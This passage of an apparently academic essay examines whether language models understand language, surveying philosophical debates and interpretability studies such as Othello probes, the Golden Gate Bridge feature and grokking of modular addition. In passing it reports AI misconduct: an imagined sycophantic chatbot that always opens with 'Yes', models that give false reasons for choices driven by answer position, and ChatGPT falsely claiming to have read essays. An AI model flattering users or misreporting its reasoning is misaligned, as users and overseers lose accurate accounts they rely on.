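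Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the user's mind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1970s. Luke's word refers to Peano because it belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to him. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, because ordinary speakers defer to experts about trees.

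In Putnam's best-known example, a planet called Twin Earth is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both write the same things about "water", but our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ. A model would end up with the same weights whichever planet's texts it learned from, so Bender and Koller are right that form alone doesn't fix reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that training texts consist of "forms with particular histories of referential use", and those histories can fix what a word refers to even if its user doesn't know them.

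Mandelkern and Linzen note that their argument is compatible with Bender and Koller's, because Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words mean, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words refer. If a word's history is enough for it to refer, a model's words could refer to Peano even if the model had learned nothing about him.

It remains unsettled whether a model belongs to our linguistic community in the way Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I am no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention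 to take part in the community's language, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it.

Others try to explain how a model's words could have meaning without a speaker's intention, and Millière and Buckner describe three such proposals. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to carry on past patterns of use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference, citing involuntary uses of names and the example of young children. Borg holds that a model's words get their standard content from inherited links to the community of speakers, even though the words express no thoughts of the model's own.

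Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name. If most of the training text containing "Muhammad" is about a famous boxer, a model that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer, which is absurd. This is a problem for any theory on which a name always refers to its most common source. It is less of a problem if context also helps determine reference, as it does when people use names, because the customer's name is in the conversation and the model's use of it traces back to him.

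### Meaning from the connections among concepts

Someone could accept that the chain back to Peano is enough for his name but doubt that it explains words like "justice". Millière and Buckner report a different reply from Piantadosi and Hill, who point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists. On their view, a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, its place in a network of inferences and associations. People use these connections when they write, so a model can learn them from text.

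Logical words are the most favourable case. Roughly, to mean "and" by a word is to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". A model can follow these rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate has the same structure. It outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and the 1s may just be high voltages. If we read 1 as "false" and 0 as "true", the same circuit computes "or". So the pattern expresses "and" only if the items it connects can already be true or false.

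Block defended conceptual roles as part of a theory of meaning, but according to Millière and Buckner, he questioned whether a conceptual role is itself a meaning or only helps to determine one. Meaning would also be unstable if every connection contributed to it. Learning one new fact about cups would change the meaning of "cup" and of every word connected with it, and no two people would ever mean quite the same thing. Block's conceptual roles also extended from sensory input to action, and a text-only model has nothing that obviously corresponds to either.

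Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, prefer a related theory from the philosopher Robert Brandom. It bases meaning on the rules of inference that speakers hold one another to, not on anything in an individual's mind, so Arai and Tsugawa needn't settle whether models have intentions. They add that truth for a model is a kind of consensus, which ratings in post-training help to establish. But raters can all agree on something false, such as that the marble is in the microwave when it is on the table.

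Twin Earth is also a problem for anyone who relies on conceptual role alone, since "water" has the same role on both planets but refers to different liquids. A more plausible view combines the two replies: history fixes what a word refers to, and conceptual role accounts for much of the rest of its meaning. Lyre takes this approach. He says that current language models have decent "functional" grounding through the role of their internal states, weak "social" grounding through the linguistic community, and indirect "causal" grounding through texts by people who have seen the world. He concludes that they understand language in an elementary sense, but his strongest reason is that they form internal models of the world, a claim that needs evidence from inside the systems.

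### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić think participants in these debates accept too much of the intention argument. They agree that today's chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but deny that a sentence needs them to mean something, even when a person produces the sentence.

Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. In a quiz, someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "rats" instead. The answer is false and loses the point, but it still has a meaning, and "rats" still means rats. In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a schoolchild but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instructions as written.

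Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that both speakers still have intentions and beliefs about English. The slips show that a sentence can mean something other than what its speaker intended, but not that it could have a meaning if nobody intended anything. Stone and Stojnić therefore need an account of what makes a string of letters English. They say that a process must have selected the string's words from a stored vocabulary, and that those words must be connected, through earlier uses, to the occasions when people first introduced them. A person's speech meets this condition and, they argue, so does a model's output, but the ants' trail doesn't. On this account, Sita's word refers to the animal because her mental vocabulary supplied that word, and she needs no separate intention.

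Stone and Stojnić also argue that rules of language, rather than speakers' intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her," the speaker obviously means Thatcher, but many people hear an unstressed "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan. They take this to show that the parallel between the clauses forces that reading. The example is less decisive than the slips, since some readers may hear nothing wrong with it, and one forced reading doesn't show that rules determine every case.

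The view that a model's sentences are meaningful has a practical advantage. ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it had read her essays. We want to call this false, and only something meaningful can be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say instead that it was false on its most natural interpretation. We can talk this way, but doing so gives us little reason to deny that the sentence had that meaning.

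### The library view and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald develop the idea that a model, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written without having thoughts of its own. On this view, which they call "bibliotechnism", a model's text has only derivative meaning, as a photocopy does. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare.

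Unlike a photocopier, though, models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from a text. Each word it copies keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that is an accident and not really a sentence. Next they consider a program that takes that sentence and swaps in another name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of a meaningful sentence. They argue that language models do something similar on a larger scale. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and they would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

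Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model would learn the same weights from it. That is true, but a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English*, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. A better objection is that a photocopier leaves the author's sentences intact, while a model combines words into claims that no author made.

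The library view has more trouble explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and give facts about that person. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference from the training text. A model could also draw a new picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, which didn't exist before.

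Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that might supply the reference, and find a difficulty with each:

| Whose intention might fix the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated replies in post-training | A model without post-training could probably do the task too. |
| The model's developers | A team might build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. |
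| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could have produced the same prompt. |
| The reader | A reader could find the same meaning in marks that wind left in sand. |

They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists ascribe intentions wherever doing so best explains behaviour, so for them this is evidence that the model has such intentions.

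Stone and Stojnić disagree. Suppose a friend playing the same game has Paul Barras in mind, but gets the history wrong and gives a similar description. Stone and Stojnić say the text is still about Robespierre, because the description fits him. This seems right for Marion Starlight, though the fit isn't perfect. The famous pamphlet sounds more like the one by the abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution.

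We can also test whether the model had anyone in mind by adapting the guessing game that Shanahan and colleagues describe. A tester could stop the Starlight story after a sentence or two, ask who it is about and regenerate the reply many times. If the answers varied among several revolutionaries, the name did not yet refer to a particular person, and the later details settled who it was. If the model named Robespierre every time, even when the opening fitted others equally well, the case for an intention would be stronger.

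### True sentences that nobody means

Whether a model means anything by its sentences is a harder question. According to the philosopher Paul Grice's influential account, if I tell you that the marble is on the table, I must intend you to believe it partly because you recognise that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions, because the raters' preferences that shape a chatbot's replies may not correspond to any particular message. For example, they imagine a flattering system that always begins with "Yes", even when it goes on to contradict the user.

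If they are right, a chatbot can produce the true English sentence "The marble is on the table", and a user can rely on it to find the marble even though no one has told the user where it is. The sentence also wouldn't show that the chatbot understood anything. The program that swaps names produces meaningful sentences too, some of them true, without understanding anything about Shakespeare or birth. Lederman and Mahowald make the same point about photocopiers.

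But a model could understand the marble puzzle without intending to inform anyone. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument counts against this only where they claim that models have no concepts of the things their words are about. That claim is about a model's internal states, and the fact that a model doesn't intend to communicate doesn't support it.

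## The objection that ascribing understanding assumes unverified facts about a model's inner workings

Many arguments about understanding depend on what happens inside a model. A critic can exploit this without claiming to know what happens there, by pointing out that the model's defenders don't know either:

1. To say that a model understands something is to say something about its inner states or processes.
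2. The model's behaviour doesn't settle what those states or processes are.
3. Nobody has verified that the model has the right ones.
4. So nobody is justified in saying that it understands.

The conclusion isn't that the model lacks understanding, only that we have no right to say it has any.

Behaviourists and interpretationists reject premise 1 because they hold that the right behaviour is enough for understanding, whatever produces it. Functionalists accept the premise, as does anyone who thinks Block's conversation machine understands nothing.

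Critics mostly argue for premise 2. In the 2026 essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro object that similar behaviour can come from "fundamentally different processes". In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs of people from photographs without people, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Marcus and his co-authors deny that this shows flexible reasoning. They also describe a comparison in which language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but for different reasons. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

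These examples show that different processes can produce the same behaviour, but that behaviour can still be evidence about the process behind it. The pigeons' success with new photographs rules out the explanation that they had memorised particular pictures. Researchers studied more of the models' behaviour, including their criteria and confidence, and discovered that the models judged news sources differently. So Marcus and his co-authors go too far when they write that similar behaviour alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support general intelligence.

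Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires assuming that we may ascribe an inner state only after checking for it by some means other than behaviour. Scientists don't generally accept such a rule. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers then found Neptune. He later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Inferring a hidden cause from its effects is reasonable but risky, and the risk depends on the rival explanations.

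### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Critics who call a model's understanding unverified or unverifiable may mean quite different things:

| Complaint | What would answer it | What follows until then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked | Examining the model | We should be less confident about its inner states, and should look |
| Nobody can check with present methods | Better methods | Claims about its inner states, including denials, have to rest on behaviour and general theory |
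| Nobody could ever check | Nothing | No evidence favours either side |

Critics are often right that nobody has checked a model's inner workings. van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's behaviour, about what information its internal activity encodes, and about whether the model uses that information. For language understanding, they rate the behavioural evidence as extensive, the evidence about encoded information as growing and the evidence about its use as sparse. For models acting as agents, they find almost no evidence from inside the systems. One reason is that researchers need access to the weights, so they mostly study small models. Developers can examine their own leading models, but outsiders may be unable to repeat the work. The criticism can also go out of date, so a critic who made it about one model in 2020 has to check whether it applies to another in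 2026.

It was once easier to argue that the available methods couldn't verify claims about a model's inner workings. According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), no technique in early 2023 could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals were behind a model's output. Methods have improved since, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that their results make it "increasingly untenable" to say that models have no understanding.

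Even with better tools, several explanations of how a model works may still fit the evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical tasks such as "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation, and several incompatible ones passed the field's standard tests perfectly. One of the networks had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the problem could be much worse in a model with billions of weights.

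Méloux and colleagues themselves ask whether we need a unique explanation. We may not need one for the marble puzzle. If every explanation that passes the tests includes a state that tracks the marble, we don't have to choose among them to say that the model tracks it. The problem is serious only if some of those explanations include such a state and others don't.

The strongest version of the objection is that nobody could ever check whether a model understands, but this version is also the least useful to a critic. Van Dijk and colleagues hold that "real" understanding, in people as in machines, involves states that are in principle inaccessible from outside. If they are right, the objection applies to people as well as models, and critics can't deny that models understand. Their view is plausible for conscious experience, because a record of every number in a model might not reveal whether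 it feels anything. It is much less plausible for the tracking and inference that functionalists look for, since engineers can read and change all those numbers.

### The demand for parity

Defenders can reply with the other-minds argument that we ascribe understanding to other people without verifying their inner states either. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their remark that we credit individual people with general intelligence on "much weaker evidence".

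Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied that the comparison is "fictitious". Vannacci argues that we don't fully know what produces human thought, but we do know the principle on which language models work, and it explains their behaviour without assuming that they understand anything. Vannacci would therefore accept that a machine had general intelligence only on evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

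This reply is a version of the superfluity argument. Its standard is too strict, because by that standard a complete account of the brain would rule out human intelligence too. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that a model's inner workings are unknown. We know the arithmetic and the training procedure, but we mostly don't know what methods the trained weights carry out. Vannacci accepts that the steps behind an output are hard to retrace.

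A better reply to the demand for parity is that people are built alike, so we can expect an adult to understand what happens to a marble when someone lifts a cup. Suppose we start out 95% sure of this, or odds of 19 to 1, but give a model odds of 1 to 10. If a correct answer to a new variant of the puzzle triples both odds, they become 57 to 1 for the adult and 3 to 10 for the model. The model then needs five more correct answers to independent questions to raise its odds above the adult's, to about 73 to 1. On these invented figures, our background knowledge about people counts for about as much as five correct answers.

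Someone who understands a test question about a marble will almost certainly understand one about a key in a drawer, because these abilities normally go together in people. They may not in a model, so a tester has to check more of them separately.

But this background knowledge doesn't verify anyone's inner states either. It gives us reason to think that other people are like us, without showing which brain processes amount to understanding. So the parity reply works against a critic who demands that we identify the mechanism first, but not against one who asks only for more evidence from a model than from a person.

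### Animals as a comparison

Animals may be a better comparison than people, because researchers can't assume that an animal takes a test the way they intended. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example much like the marble puzzle. An experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and shows the dog that the container is empty. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the container distracted the dogs and they followed it instead. Several independent measures now indicate that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

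The opposite mistake is more famous. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was responding to cues that his owner gave without realising it. Voudouris and colleagues recommend testing AI systems with both errors in mind.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether to guard against overestimating or underestimating animals' mental abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, recounts that George Romanes studied animals in the nineteenth century by imagining what he would do in their place. C. Lloyd Morgan objected that we shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain its behaviour. Jacques Loeb went further and treated animals as automatons driven by stimuli. Much later, Frans de Waal warned against treating a lack of evidence as evidence of absence.

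Morgan's rule is hard to apply to language models because it assumes a ranking of faculties. Recalling a proof might count as lower than constructing one, but recall can't explain a proof that nobody had written. It is also unclear whether counting the letters in "strawberry" is a lower faculty than proving a theorem, since the counting has been surprisingly difficult for models.

The comparison with animals shows that scientists can reasonably ascribe an ability before they know its mechanism, if they vary the tests and rule out cues. Dogs, however, share ancestry and much of their brain structure with us, and they don't raise the gaming problem. Ascribing an ability to a model therefore has less background support than ascribing it to a dog, and tests of models need stricter controls.

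### Denials are claims about inner workings too

People are often more confident that models don't understand than the unverifiability objection justifies. *AI and World Models* (2026) calls it a "false assumption" that a language model has mental states like a person's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Goddu and colleagues' view that such models don't know anything in the human sense, and that ascribing even part of human knowledge to them is "misguided and downright dangerous". Lin notes that publishers' rules for authors describe language models as unable to replicate human "creative and critical thinking", which builds a contested theory into editorial policy.

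Tomer Ullman, who tested models with the transparent bag of popcorn, was more careful. In a passage that Keller and Eisenmann quote, he calls the models "opaque containers" and says their contents are "probably not Theory-of-Mind", the ability to track what others believe. This is still a claim about inner workings based on behaviour. Such claims are legitimate, but a critic who accepts this one can't also say that behaviour is never evidence about a model's inner states.

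When a model answers new questions correctly, understanding would help to explain its answers. Anyone who denies that it understands therefore needs a better rival explanation or an independent reason to rule understanding out. We can assume by default that a refrigerator doesn't understand, without examining it, because it does nothing that understanding would help to explain.

### The wrong kind of history

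A model's history might provide such a reason. Bender and colleagues infer from a language model's training that it has no picture of the world or of its reader's mind. Grzankowski and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. A system can learn to produce coherent text by becoming good at predicting words, or by living among speakers and working out what they intend.
2. Only the history of living among speakers produces understanding.
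3. Language models learned by predicting words.
4. So a model's coherent text is no evidence that it understands.

A critic who argues this way doesn't need to look inside the model, because we know how developers trained it. That is a considerable advantage over the unverifiability objection.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the argument depends on proving a negative, namely that a model has no representation of its reader's mind. The fact that nobody built one in doesn't prove this, because the model might have formed one while learning to predict what people write. They think this is especially plausible in post-training, where the reward often comes from a second model that estimates what people prefer.

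They also object that the argument assumes a contested theory of what understanding requires. Critics sometimes make a similar assumption when they say that a model can't feel pain because it has no body. Models do lack bodies, but cognitive scientists dispute whether pain requires one.

The two replies answer different versions of the argument. If the critic means that training a model to predict words couldn't have given it the right inner states, the claim is empirical, and finding such states would refute it. A thorough search that found none would be some evidence for the critic, so the phrase "proving a negative" makes the claim sound harder to investigate than it is.

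But the critic may mean that understanding consists partly in having the right history, so that no inner state could make up for the lack of it. Donald Davidson imagined "Swampman", an exact copy of himself that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He held that the copy would have no thoughts and that its words would mean nothing, because it had never learned them from anyone. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe, since the copy could finish Davidson's half-written papers. Even someone who agrees with Davidson needs a further argument to show that models lack understanding, because models did learn from people's words.

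Grzankowski and colleagues place the burden of proof on those who say that a model's history rules out understanding, while Vannacci places it on those who say that a model is intelligent. Neither rule is needed, because anyone who claims that a model does or doesn't understand has to give evidence, and anyone who says only that the evidence is insufficient has to explain what is missing.

### What a model says about itself

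We can't reliably learn about a model's inner states by asking it, because post-training can make it more likely to write either "I kept track of the marble" or "I only predict words and understand nothing". Even a true answer may prove little. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, because it was trained to, without inspecting anything.

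The same paper sets stricter conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate and caused by the state it describes. The model must not infer the state from text it has already produced, and it must have registered that it was in that state, rather than just putting the state into words. So a model isn't introspecting if it rereads its answer "on the table" and concludes that it must have been tracking the marble.

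Models' explanations are often not even accurate. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which the correct option came first in every example. The models began to favour the first option, but usually gave other reasons for their choices.

The evidence that models have special access to their own states is mixed. In one experiment that van Duijn and colleagues cite, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that accurate behaviour alone often can't establish introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal state can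 change what it reports, but researchers had to intervene inside the model to find this out.

Asking a model to rate its own state can also change that state, as *Don't Ask* (2026) found. The paper recommends against using such a rating as a measure unless researchers have shown that it tracks the model's state before the question.

People's reports about their own minds aren't perfectly reliable either. In experiments on "choice blindness", people give reasons for a choice they didn't make after an experimenter secretly swaps the options. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people's reports reflected both internal evidence of their decision and misleading feedback. The feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. So unreliable reports don't show that a speaker has no access to their own states. For people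 and models alike, we need to know what information a particular report reflects. Until someone has checked this for a model, its reports can't replace an examination of its inner workings.

### What to say in the meantime

Suppose a model has answered twenty varied marble questions correctly and nobody has examined its inner workings. We could withhold judgement about whether it understands, say that it does unless we find a reason to doubt it, or ascribe only the specific abilities it has shown.

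Withholding judgement avoids both errors that worry animal researchers, but it means we can't deny understanding either. It also ignores evidence. Twenty correct answers should raise our confidence even if they don't make us certain, and a user still has to decide whether to rely on the next one.

Grzankowski and colleagues prefer to ascribe undemanding states such as beliefs by default. They count even Jerry Fodor's account of belief as undemanding, though it defines a belief as an internal state with a certain content and causal role. On that account, ascribing a belief by default means guessing about a model's inner workings, and only further evidence can show whether the guess is right. The default is also weaker where we know of a likely shortcut, as with famous riddles.

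Lin recommends asking which tasks a system reliably performs, and under what conditions. The conditions matter. In a 2024 trial of medical diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors using conventional resources, yet doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those without. In a later trial, doctors and the AI system made separate assessments, which the system then combined. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

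We can test a specified ability without knowing what produces it. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to answer a given set of questions satisfactorily, and estimates this ability from a sample of the questions. If a model would get at least 1% of the questions wrong, its chance of answering all 300 in a random sample correctly is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on such a sample is therefore good evidence that its error rate is below 1%.

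For most practical purposes, this is the best of the three policies. It commits us to no more than the tests support and lets us rely on a model for some tasks while distrusting it on others. But the calculation covers only questions drawn from the same set. If someone replaces the cup with a net or the table with a moving train, we can't tell from the sample alone whether the model will still succeed, because that depends on how it arrived at the earlier answers.

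## What researchers have found inside models

Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at an answer by examining and altering the numbers it computes along the way. They can now use these methods to check some versions of the claim that a model only continues patterns of words.

### Testing for an inner state

A model that correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may rely on an internal state that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner use this example to explain how researchers can test such a claim, by checking that the state carries information about the subject and that the model uses that information to choose the verb.

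Researchers look for the information with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read one thing from a model's internal activity. They run the model on many sentences, record the vector at a chosen layer, and label each vector "singular" or "plural". The simplest kind of probe, a linear one, learns a list of weights w and a number b, and computes a score for each vector x:

score = w · x + b.

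A positive score means "plural" and a negative one "singular". Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each and the probe had learned w = (1, −2) and b = 0.5. The vector (3, 1) would score 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe would classify it as plural. The vector (1, 2) would score 1 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5, which means singular. If the probe also classifies sentences outside its training set correctly, the model's activity contains the information.

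A model may not use the information that its internal activity carries. Researchers therefore also intervene, changing that activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity. The model then got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

Researchers can also test whether a model's mistakes come from errors in its internal state. For example, a model might write "The key to the cabinets are". If a probe detects "plural" in the model's activity, and shifting that activity towards "singular" makes the model write "is", then the wrong internal state probably caused the wrong verb.

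Even together, the three results don't settle what the state is about. It could mean "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb comes next", and both readings fit the probe and the interventions equally well. But in the mistake with "The key to the cabinets", the state was false on the first reading and true on the second, because a plural verb did come next. So we can call the state wrong only if we already have a theory of content, which explains what makes a state about one thing and not another. If content depends on what learning selected a state to do, this state is about subjects provided that training kept it because tracking subjects improved the model's predictions.

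Researchers can also know which concepts a state involves without knowing what the model believes. Chalmers points out that a system with active concepts for killing and for humans could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either could be a goal, a belief or just a supposition. Likewise, concepts for a marble and a microwave could both be active whether the model takes the marble to be in the microwave or has ruled this out.

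### A board that nobody showed the network

The best-known use of these methods involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs, which can change many times in a game.

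In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as GPT-2 on 20 million games of Othello. Each game was a list of the squares played, in order, with random but legal moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still just 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain its performance.

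They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. As a control, they did the same with a network whose weights were still random.

| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The control matters because a two-layer probe is itself a small network and might compute the board state on its own. If it had, it should also have succeeded with the random network.

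Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Without this intervention, the average would have been 2.68. The method worked equally well on another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, against 2.59). Those positions can't have occurred in training, so the network must have computed its moves from the altered board.

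In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had done so badly. Those probes were trained to read whether each disc was black or white, but the network represented whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's turn, so no single direction in the network's activity stands for "black". Linear probes trained to read "mine" or "opponent's" succeeded, and Nanda and colleagues could then control the network's moves just by adding and subtracting vectors.

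Two later analyses, both from 2024 and cited by Millière and Buckner, suggest that the network works out the board by adding up the results of many local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than by following a single consistent procedure. One rule, for example, updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how long the game has lasted and favour moves at the edge of the board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues also found hints that the network chooses moves differently near the end, perhaps because a shortcut is good enough once few squares are left.

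These findings weaken the claim that the network has a model of Othello the way a good player does. There is also no evidence that it uses its representation of the board to try out sequences of future moves. But many of the local rules are about discs and squares, which the training data never described. Similarly, a courier who knows a city only through hundreds of facts about particular junctions has no map, and may get lost when a road closes, but still knows a good deal about the city.

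### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A chatbot needs many more concepts than an Othello network. The superposition hypothesis is that a model fits them in by giving each concept its own direction in a layer's vectors and letting the directions overlap slightly, so that a layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons (its individual units). To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activity from a very long list of components, using only a few at a time. Many of these components, called features, correspond to something recognisable.

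In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz discuss one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge was named, described as "the colored bridge in SF", mentioned in other languages or shown in a photograph. The feature responded most strongly to this bridge and weakly to some similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

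Templeton and colleagues also fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it didn't have one. After this change, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables.

The range of things the feature responds to is better evidence of a concept than that reply, which made the feature famous. The feature responds to descriptions in several languages and to photographs, so it can't depend on particular words. The intervention proves that the feature can affect what Claude writes, but only at a strength that never occurs in normal use. It is therefore little evidence of how much the feature contributes when someone asks an ordinary question about San Francisco.

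Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders discover a model's own features, since some of the features they find may be statistical artefacts. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders could "interpret" even networks with random weights. So even when a feature has a convincing label, researchers still need to test whether it responds specifically to that concept and whether the model uses it, as Templeton and colleagues did for the bridge feature.

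### From memorised sums to a rule

Researchers have also watched a network move from memorising answers to using a rule. In another 2023 study, described by Beckmann and Queloz, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps round to 13. The network received many sums with their answers, but not the rule.

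A model trained on sums soon got every training sum right but failed on sums it hadn't seen, as we would expect if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". It occurred only when training penalised large weights, which in effect penalised storing a separate answer for every sum.

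Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. It turned each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers became a matter of making one rotation after another. It gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is how many times faster than the basic clock a particular "clock" turns. The cosine is largest when a + b and c land on the same point, so the correct answer always gets the top score.

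The network needed several clocks because one clock barely separates neighbouring answers. Here are the scores for 55 + 71 on three clocks, chosen for illustration (the real network used five):

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.994 | −0.608 | 1.38 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 0.44 |

On the slowest clock, 12 scores almost as high as 13. On the second, 69 does too, even though it is about half the full cycle of numbers away from 13. Only 13, the correct answer, scores highly on all three clocks.

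Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different points in training to find out when the rule developed. The parts that carried out the rotations formed while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums became perfect only afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. So the rule grew gradually, although the improvement in behaviour looked sudden.

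This is a very clear case of a network learning a rule, but the network had nothing else to learn. A model trained on general text has many other uses for its weights, and a mixture of methods might be enough for it. Claude 3.5 seems to use such a mixture when it adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third works out that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce 95. None of these mechanisms is a stored answer to "36 + 59", but the combination also differs from the single procedure that children learn at school.

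### Three tiers, applied to the marble

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers. In conceptual understanding, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects concepts into facts and keeps those facts up to date, as the Othello network does when it tracks the board. In principled understanding, it finds a rule that connects many facts, as the network for modular addition did.

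We can say what each tier would require in a model that answers the marble puzzle, and how researchers might look for it:

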